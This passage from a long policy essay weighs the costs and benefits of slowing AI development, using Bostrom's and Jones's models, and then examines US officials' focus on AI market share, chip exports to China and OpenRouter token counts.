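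The claim about companies is ordinary economics. A company's owners get rich if its gamble succeeds, but if it kills everyone, eight billion other people who had no say die with them. No court can award damages after extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company can't pay more than it owns. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because they tempt such actors to launch sooner.

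Whether delay helps depends on what people do with the time. Landau-Taylor complained that advocates of delay "cannot articulate any mechanism" by which going slower leads to more care. Nick Bostrom has since described one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a highly capable system but have not yet released it, because researchers can then test the real system in confinement and use it to speed up their own work. He thinks safety progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months. If he is right, a delay at that point is worth much more than the same delay years earlier.

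### The policies, and how effective altruists divide over them

People who accept the argument can support quite different policies:

- Testing rules make developers check a model for dangerous abilities before they release it.
- Disclosure rules make them publish their test results, safety plans or accidents.
- Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model.
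- Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so that they have a financial reason to avoid it.
- Compute thresholds limit rules, or bans, to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- Pauses stop training or release altogether for a time.

Even "pause" is ambiguous. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a long moratorium, which its supporters see as the way to win, from measures that only slow AI down.

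In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked readers of the same forum to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidizing superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Of the 39 who voted, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold made it necessary. Another 31% preferred other regulation, 5% were neutral, and 5% wanted to speed up AI at a relatively safe American laboratory. In a companion poll of 27 people, roughly 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company. About half of those accepted work on making models more capable, while the rest accepted only safety work.

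A few dozen volunteers can show how widely effective altruists' views range, but not what effective altruists think on average. Matthew Barnett, the voter most favorable to acceleration when he commented, wanted no regulation for now because he considers existing AI about as risky as smartphones. He would add liability rules once AI agents become much better.

In November 2026, people inside and outside EA began a related argument over tactics. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposed SURA, a campaign for companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a more limited plan, in which one developer stops making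 its models more capable, moves staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody else follows.

Others try to make AI safer from inside the companies. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, wrote in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development needs the ability to hold AI back when necessary, as well as better ways to make AI safe and measure risk. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that EA cannot lead the opposition because it has become too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to look beyond traditional safety work to problems such as AI welfare, AI persuasion and the concentration of power.

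### What a year of delay costs

Anyone who wants to slow AI has to show that the benefit exceeds the cost. Delay is worthwhile when:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy > cost of waiting

Suppose that AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, and count only people who are alive now. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 62 million a year. An AI catastrophe could kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so a year's delay would lose as many lives as a rise of about 0.76 percentage points in the risk of killing everyone. If a year of safety work would lower that risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million lives on average, and waiting would be worthwhile. If it would lower the risk only to 9.5%, it would save 41 million, fewer than the 62 million who would die during the delay.

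This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because some of the people who died during that year would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The break-even reduction is about 0.69 percentage points at a 10% risk and about 0.38 at a 50% risk, so a year of safety work has to achieve less when AI is more dangerous.

Assuming that AI would end all deaths strongly favours the accelerationists. If it ended only a tenth of them, a year's delay would result in about 6 million more deaths, and the break-even reduction would be less than 0.08 points. The calculation also counts every death equally. That is reasonable if AI would give everyone centuries of extra life, since a person who died at 85 the year before such an AI arrived would miss those centuries too. If AI only improved medicine a little, the old would lose much less by waiting than the young would lose by extinction. The calculation also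 leaves out people not yet born and any other effects, good or bad, that AI might have on the living.

The argument for delay also leaves out other threats to humanity that AI might help to remove. In Denkenberger's example, those threats carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and AI built today would carry a 10% risk. Waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk from other sources, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI to below 9%.

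The reduction in risk is the hardest number to estimate. Demographers can count deaths, but nobody has measured how much safer an extra year of work would make AI.

### Counting future people

Bostrom gave the best-known longtermist answer in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which begins with an argument for speed. Stars are burning without anyone using their energy. By his more conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

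Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should nonetheless put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of what humanity could have, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

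This depends on humanity being fairly safe afterward. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century were just as dangerous, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one more on average. That is still a great deal, but far less than ten million years. Longtermists can reply that the risk should fall once people have learned to handle dangerous technologies. If it does, the expected benefit is again enormous, but that estimate is only as reliable as the forecast of falling risk.

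Bostrom also noted in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. If some of those people could live to enjoy the new technology, someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, because those who die before it arrives miss out.

### Bostrom's case for speed

In 2026 Bostrom worked out what this second view implies. He compared building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because everyone alive will die fairly soon without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it at once gives people more years on average than never building it whenever:

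(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But the choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asked how long people should wait while safety improves:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the best delay in years, p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the fraction in brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table below gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

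| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come at moderate rates of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and the work is soon done when it is very fast. Most of the delays remained modest when Bostrom added impatience, risk aversion and a better quality of life. He favors "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

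The waits are short largely because Bostrom simplified the death rate. To give people an average of 40 years left to live, he assumed a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people die old, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his formula implies. With the actual death rate of 0.76% a year, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months, or somewhat less if we account for an ageing population. For a 5% risk falling at the same rate, the result is still "launch now".

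Häggström called Bostrom's position "abhorrent". He objected that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had done much to establish, and that it ignores what people want. He doubted that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thought nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

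Bostrom had said that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he left future generations for later work. The objection about consent is harder to answer. Bostrom noted that the old and the sick should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and an average across everyone hides that conflict. But a consent requirement is hard for either side to meet, because people who are dying now have not agreed to wait.

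### Growth against survival

Many accelerationists talk more about prosperity than about immortality. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk prosperity could justify. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, he said that AI might be more important than the internet but could "potentially be more dangerous than nuclear weapons".

In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows from c₀ at a rate g, and each year carries a risk δ of extinction:

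consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)
chance of survival = e^(−δT)

It is worth continuing until:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

In this equation, u(c) is the well-being from a year of consumption c, and u′(c) is the gain from a little more consumption. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, so AI is worth running until v rises from 6 to 10. At a 2% risk, g/δ is only 5, which is already below v, so society should not start.

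How long it takes v to rise depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years.

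When γ is 2, well-being also has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American today is at 6 and nobody can exceed 7, however rich they become. Someone choosing between their present life and infinite wealth should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. They should accept less if, as in Jones's fuller model, they would have grown richer anyway. That model has a single risk of extinction at the start and allows AI to reduce other deaths as well. Society should use the AI if the risk is below these limits:

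| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the usual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones called his yearly risks "completely made up", and doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from running AI for 40 years to never using it. But comparing the columns still shows that, unless γ is close to 1, even limitless wealth justifies only a small risk, whereas longer lives justify a large one, because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Accelerationists therefore have a much better argument in medicine than in Andreessen's promise of nearly free goods. Jones also pointed out that people in poor countries have more reason to accept the risk than people in rich ones, because they gain more from extra consumption.

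Caring more about the future can raise the tolerable risk further. When Jones discounted the future less and assumed that AI would halve death rates, the tolerable risk rose above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. This doesn't contradict "Astronomical Waste", because Jones compared using AI with never using it. If people could have the same long lives later and more safely, someone who cared about distant generations would still wait.

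Jones left safety research and delay out of his model. Houlden (2024) added them in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that pausing was sometimes the best choice. Jones also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

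### Accelerationist objections

Landau-Taylor regarded most of these numbers as worthless. No one has a sound method for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and he argued that stating a guess as a probability doesn't improve it. He called attempts to change the timing "fumbling in the dark". He is right that the estimates are weak, but anyone who rejects a year's delay because of the deaths it would cause is also guessing that the delay would reduce the risk by less than about 0.75 percentage points.

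Uncertainty favors some kinds of caution over others. Bostrom modeled a case in which nobody knows how dangerous a new system is, but tests give imperfect clues. The best plan was to launch early if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing, which did better than any launch date fixed in advance. This supports testing, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result, but it doesn't support a long pause regardless of what the tests find.

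The deaths that Andreessen blamed on delay are a serious harm, and people who want a pause should say how many they expect. But a pause may not have to delay all of AI's benefits. Researchers already use specialized AI to study proteins and discover drugs, and a rule for the most powerful general models could exempt those tools. This argument weakens as general models do more of the research.

Others share Verdon's fear of the power that caution would give regulators. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training at a DealBook panel in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Landau-Taylor added that governments convinced of AI's importance will develop it for war rather than stop it. Bostrom shares both worries. He preferred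 a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, since that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he put the current lead at a few months, so such a pause would be short. A global ban could last far longer but would need the most policing. Verdon recognized that leaving AI alone carries a similar danger if one company wins the race outright.

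Landau-Taylor also denied that more time would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse at hard problems. If so, a delay would leave the decision to less competent people. That is a good reason to doubt that governments will use a pause well, but safety researchers could still make progress during it.

Another objection to caution is that rivals, above all China, will not wait. In *Open Thread 427*, Alexander accepted that there are good objections to a pause but complained that most public debate stops at the false claim that a pause must be unilateral. Supporters usually want an international agreement, and Bostrom suggested that the United States and China could suspend large training runs while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. But each side would have to trust the other's motives. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower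 pace in September 2026, China dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but weak against tests that take a few weeks.

A pause might also never end. wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart, so stopping now would probably bring on an "AI winter". In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) found this fear baffling and likened it to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little.

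Grace may be right that people wouldn't forget about such a useful technology forever, but even a temporary pause could do harm. If AI would end all deaths, a thirty-year delay would mean about 1.9 billion deaths that it could have prevented, as many as would be expected from a 23-percentage-point rise in the risk that AI kills everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 10% and counts only people now alive should oppose a pause they expect to last thirty years, even if it would make AI perfectly safe, while someone who also counts future generations could easily accept it.

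## Why do some policymakers measure success in AI by market share?

The officials who shaped US AI policy in 2025 measured success by market share, which is simpler than weighing lives and incomes against the risk of extinction, as Bostrom and Jones did. In a speech that June, David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, said he wanted American technology to become the standard and that "you can measure that in terms of market share". MeriTalk reported that he would consider the United States to have won if, in five years, its technology makes up about 80% of global compute, the computing power that AI runs on.

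Sacks applied the same figure to companies in July. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) quotes him as saying that if Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment, had 80% of the market instead, "it means we did something very, very wrong". In September Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said that "the metric is market share". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, although Chinese use is hard to track. In four months the two men had proposed measuring computing power, companies' market share and tokens.

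Sacks argued that to win the race with China, American companies must out-innovate Chinese ones, and America must build more computing power and have the largest "ecosystem" of partners and customers. He thought Washington struggled most with the ecosystem, because regulators want to restrict technology while Silicon Valley wants people to adopt it.

Sacks and Krishnan both came from venture capital, and Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen's firm. But their goal differs from e/acc's. Beff's thermodynamics and Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge give no reason to care which country's companies spread a technology. If millions of people adopt a free Chinese model, technology has advanced, but the United States is doing worse by Sacks's measure.

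### How the goal became policy

In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with it. According to Kharon, the rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for high-end chips and some AI models, with countries divided into three tiers. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. Sacks complained that Washington had treated diffusion as "a dirty word", when it "is how technology companies win".

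The department kept many restrictions on China. On the same day it warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), later guidance confirmed that firms headquartered in China still need a license for advanced chips.

Sacks and Krishnan then produced *America's AI Action Plan*, which has more than 90 recommendations. Sacks's podcast co-hosted the launch event that July (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*), and the guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose chips the export rules cover. The plan calls for the worldwide adoption of American systems, hardware and standards. The think tank CNAS (2025) saw this as a marked change from Biden's approach, which had relied heavily on controlling chip exports.

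The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), signed the same day, created a program to pursue that goal. The government invites groups of companies to offer foreign customers a complete package of hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. It can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk.

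The program drew 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages from a "menu", and the groups will get faster export reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. A second phase, which opened on November 30, lets companies apply for single deals without offering a full stack.

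It's unclear how much of this business the program creates. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration not to use the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If a customer would have bought the product without help, the sale can count as another export under the program without raising America's market share.

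### Selling chips to China

China is the hardest case for measuring success by market share because it is both a large market and the main rival. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reported that the administration reversed the decision three months later.

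In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan defended the sales by saying that China was getting only older chips, and not in large quantities. Dario Amodei argued that the exports are self-defeating even for someone who cares only about market share, because American chips, including older ones, help Chinese companies build better models. Krishnan countered that when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue it could have spent developing better chips.

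In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The seller has to show that the sales won't make American customers wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory has to test the shipments. The seller also can't sell China more than half as many of a chip as it has shipped to US customers, which limits China to a third of the combined total.

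Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July, however, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

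Much of the resistance came from Beijing. In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, but required each company to keep most of its allowance of reportedly up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it was too late for Nvidia because domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better American hardware. That suggests Krishnan was right that Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei, but it also explains why his policy failed, since China could see the same thing and refuse to buy.

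Amodei's objection has some support too. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says the training may have happened in data centers outside China. If the signs are right, American hardware helped build models that now compete with American ones. But the chips were banned, so their use is better evidence that Chinese companies can get around export controls than that licensed sales of H200s did harm.

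On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration tried to block China's indirect access to chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires overseas data centers to identify their end users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the rule is temporary and followed Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

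Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China the same week. Huang had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", and Nvidia stood to gain if Washington agreed. Its licensed sales there came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was only about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue, but critics trace as much as 20% to demand linked to China, including purchases in other countries. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. Amodei isn't neutral either, because Anthropic competes with Chinese models and doesn't sell chips.

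### Is a large share worth having?

Nobody wants market share for its own sake. Sacks and those who agree with him expect it to bring other advantages:

- Widely used technology becomes the standard, so later customers choose it too.
- Sales pay for research, which keeps the leader ahead.
- Countries that depend on American technology have to take American wishes into account.

The claim about standards fits infrastructure best. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* compares AI to the Suez Canal. Britain opposed the canal, then bought a 44% share once its trade depended on it. Huawei already offers governments data centers, networks, software, training and maintenance in one package. A country that takes the package may keep buying from Huawei even if rivals sell better chips, because replacing one part could mean retraining staff and rebuilding everything connected to it.

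Models are much easier to replace. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one service, publishes usage figures for each model. *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the most used model in the first week of December 2025, with about 12% of all tokens. In one week the following October, the top five models were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. Still, a lead that can disappear in ten months is weak evidence that a model has become a standard.

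Nvidia can spend more on research when it sells more, but the link is weaker than it sounds. When the company has more orders than it can fill, a chip it doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer, and it earns about the same. Nvidia executive Colette Kress cited a backlog of orders for newer chips when she said that leaving China wouldn't hurt overall revenue. The government also undermined its own argument by routing the H200s through the United States to collect a 25% tariff, because if money helps Chinese companies build faster, it would help American companies too. Axios made a similar point about an earlier demand for a cut of chipmakers' sales to China.

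Dependence does give leverage. Under the November rule, data-center owners in Malaysia or Singapore have to answer the U.S. government's questions because they want American chips. But using that leverage gives customers a reason to escape it, and some may turn to rival chipmakers. The government has even cut off access to American models, through export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted those controls in July 2026 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). After seeing this, a foreign hospital or bank might well prefer a model that nobody can withdraw.

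Many Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, so customers can run copies on their own machines. This wins users but gives up much of China's leverage over them, because Beijing can't take back a copy that is already on a server in Brazil. Beijing might still gain influence over the tools and habits of developers who use the models.

Even if all three claims were true, market share would not measure accidents. An airline can carry 80% of a country's passengers and still have a terrible safety record. A large share might make an accident worse, since a flaw common to American models would affect more people if 80% of the world used them.

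Sacks argues that the danger from AI looks smaller than people feared. In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reports. He said five American companies were competing closely, so no single company or system held all the power. He added that models could not set their own goals and needed people to prompt them heavily and check their work.

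Close competition makes it harder for one company to take control, but it also gives every company a reason to cut corners, which is why many effective altruists worry about it. People also prompt the models much less now. By November 2026, 79% of the tokens sent through OpenRouter came from accounts that behaved like agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, up from 19% a year earlier. A person may have been watching some of those agents closely, and none of this shows that AI chooses its own goals. But Sacks describes a model that waits for instructions at each step, and that no longer matches most of the use on that platform.

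### Who is ahead depends on what you count

Suppose American models handle 40 units of work at $10 each, and Chinese models handle 60 units at $1 each.

| | Units | Price | Revenue | Share of use | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 40 | $10 | $400 | 40% | 87% |
| Chinese models | 60 | $1 | $60 | 60% | 13% |

China leads in use, while the United States leads in revenue. Whether this should worry American policymakers depends on whether they value market share because they think use creates standards or because they think revenue pays for research.

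The actual token figures look bad for the United States. OpenRouter handled 172 trillion tokens from October 5 to 11, 2026. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state-linked Global Times, credited Chinese models with 86.7 trillion (50%) and American models with 19 trillion (11%). By the week ending November 22, Chinese models had 111 trillion out of 210 trillion (53%), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

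The two countries' totals for October almost certainly cover only the models near the top of the rankings. They add up to only 61% of all tokens, even though few other countries make popular models, and the five most popular Chinese models account for 94% of the Chinese total. If every uncounted token went to an American model, the American share would be just under 50% instead of 11%, and China would still be slightly ahead.

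Measuring market share by tokens also gives agents a lot of weight. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenRouter's study, reports that the average agent request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's. Agents often resend the same instructions and files at every step. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending and 21% of the answers generated. A cheap model that reads the same file fifty times can therefore have a larger token share than an expensive model that solves the problem after reading it once.

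In that October week, the leading Chinese models handled 4.6 times as many tokens as the leading American ones, so the American models earned more if their average price was more than 4.6 times as high. Sacks estimated in 2025 that open models cost 10% to 20% as much as the best closed ones. If the Chinese models were that much cheaper than the American ones, the American models would have earned roughly 52% to 69% of the two groups' combined revenue. If the Chinese models were only 40% cheaper, the American share would have been about 27%. The most popular Chinese models were mostly small, cheap "Flash" versions, which makes the larger price gap more likely.

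OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. It doesn't count questions people type into ChatGPT, what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or what Chinese users do in Chinese apps. Its customers are developers who want to compare prices, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere.

China's lead is clearest in open-weight models. Its developers' models accounted for 83% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on such models over the year. The gap in downloads is smaller. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers had 17% of recent downloads and American developers had 15.8%. But download counts don't measure use, since a downloaded model might serve a million customers or never be run.

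The opposite is true of chips. Nvidia alone earned more than $115 billion in a quarter, and Chinese companies go to great lengths to use its products. But American chips have little of the market inside China, so their overall share is lower when China is counted.

Some uses of AI are hard to assign to one country's market share. CSIS reports that many American companies are trying Chinese models but running them on American platforms. The chips are probably American too. Krishnan wants the world to use the whole American stack, but an American company can gain customers for one layer by helping a foreign rival in another, as Nvidia does when it sells chips to a Chinese laboratory.

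### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. It cost roughly 40% less, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights later that month.

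Sacks called the result "concerning". He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese laboratory could match the best American models at some tasks, but China's lead in tokens began more than two months before the model came out. Yicai Global's count of 30 straight weeks goes back to the beginning of May. Kimi also wasn't among the five most popular models in the October ranking. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first with 41 trillion tokens, about 24% of the platform's total, followed by models from Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth.

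These customers often did not choose the most capable model. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in September that Chinese models led in use despite being less intelligent. Between January and late November, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per million tokens fell from 88 cents to 14 cents. OpenRouter attributed 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models. The number of paid tokens rose 52-fold while spending rose only 8.4-fold, so most of the added tokens were bought at low prices.

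### A lead as time for safety

People who favor caution often want the United States to be ahead too, but their reason is that a longer lead allows more time for safety work. The pause that Bostrom prefers can last only as long as the leading developer stays ahead.

Market share is a poor guide to how much time a developer has before competitors catch up. A country whose models serve 80% of the world but are only two weeks ahead has far less time to spare than a country with 20% of the market and a one-year lead. Selling H200 chips to Chinese laboratories raises America's share of the chip market but probably shortens its lead in models. This is why some people who fear an AI catastrophe agree with China hawks about export controls, despite having little else in common with them.

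The cautious argument is also incomplete, because a lead makes nobody safer until the leader uses it to work on safety. A company six months ahead of China may be only a few weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stops to test, that competitor may overtake it. Sacks regards five closely matched American companies as ideal. For someone who wants time for safety, such close competition is a reason to have a common rule, since a testing requirement that binds all five lets them slow down together without any losing its place.

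People can therefore draw different conclusions from Kimi K3, depending on what they want a lead for. Sacks concluded that America can't risk approval gates. A cautious person might conclude that America needs tighter controls on chips or an agreement with China, because there is less time than people thought.

### Do safety rules reduce a country's share?

Kimi K3 is weak evidence that American approval rules help Chinese companies catch up. The approval system that Sacks opposed was still a proposal, so it can't explain why Moonshot had caught up. His warning makes some sense as a forecast, because American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. A rule that delays American models would therefore not delay their open-weight Chinese rivals.

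China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The rules mainly concern political content and don't cover services sold only abroad, so they are little help in estimating what safety testing would cost. But China's example shows that an industry can grow quickly even when companies need approval to launch at home.

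Some rules do reduce sales. A ban on selling a product reduces its share to zero wherever the ban applies, and one such ban forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Jefferies is right about the November rule, it will cost one American company more than $40 billion in a year. The administration imposed both restrictions in the name of national security while promoting exports. Even officials who want a bigger market share will therefore give up some of it when they think the danger is serious enough.

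The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence about the effects of rules that fall short of a ban. Economists found that after the law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and new apps arrived at half the previous rate. Many of the lost apps had few users, and a law that covers every small developer differs from one that covers a handful of companies with billions of dollars. Still, the result suggests that compliance is a burden. Axios also lists regulatory uncertainty, along with cost and control, among the reasons businesses are turning to open-weight models. A clear rule may therefore drive away fewer customers than a long debate about what the rule will be.

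The cost of a delay depends on its length. Suppose a model sells for six months before a better one replaces it, and safety tests take up the first four weeks. In a steady market, the company loses 15% of its sales. If the market grows as fast as OpenRouter's did in 2026, about 9% a week, the company loses only about 5%, because most of the sales come later. This assumes that customers who chose another model in the meantime are willing to switch, as they clearly are on OpenRouter. With a year's delay, the model would be out of date before anyone could buy it.

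A long pause, a strict licensing system or a ban on publishing weights would therefore conflict with the goal of winning the market, and supporters of those policies should admit it. Rules that make companies publish their safety plans, report accidents or spend a few weeks testing would interfere with that goal much less. The Action Plan itself calls for investment in AI evaluations, research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and government checks on the national security risks of frontier models. Krishnan, who warned against heavy regulation, accepted that the government has a role in testing standards.

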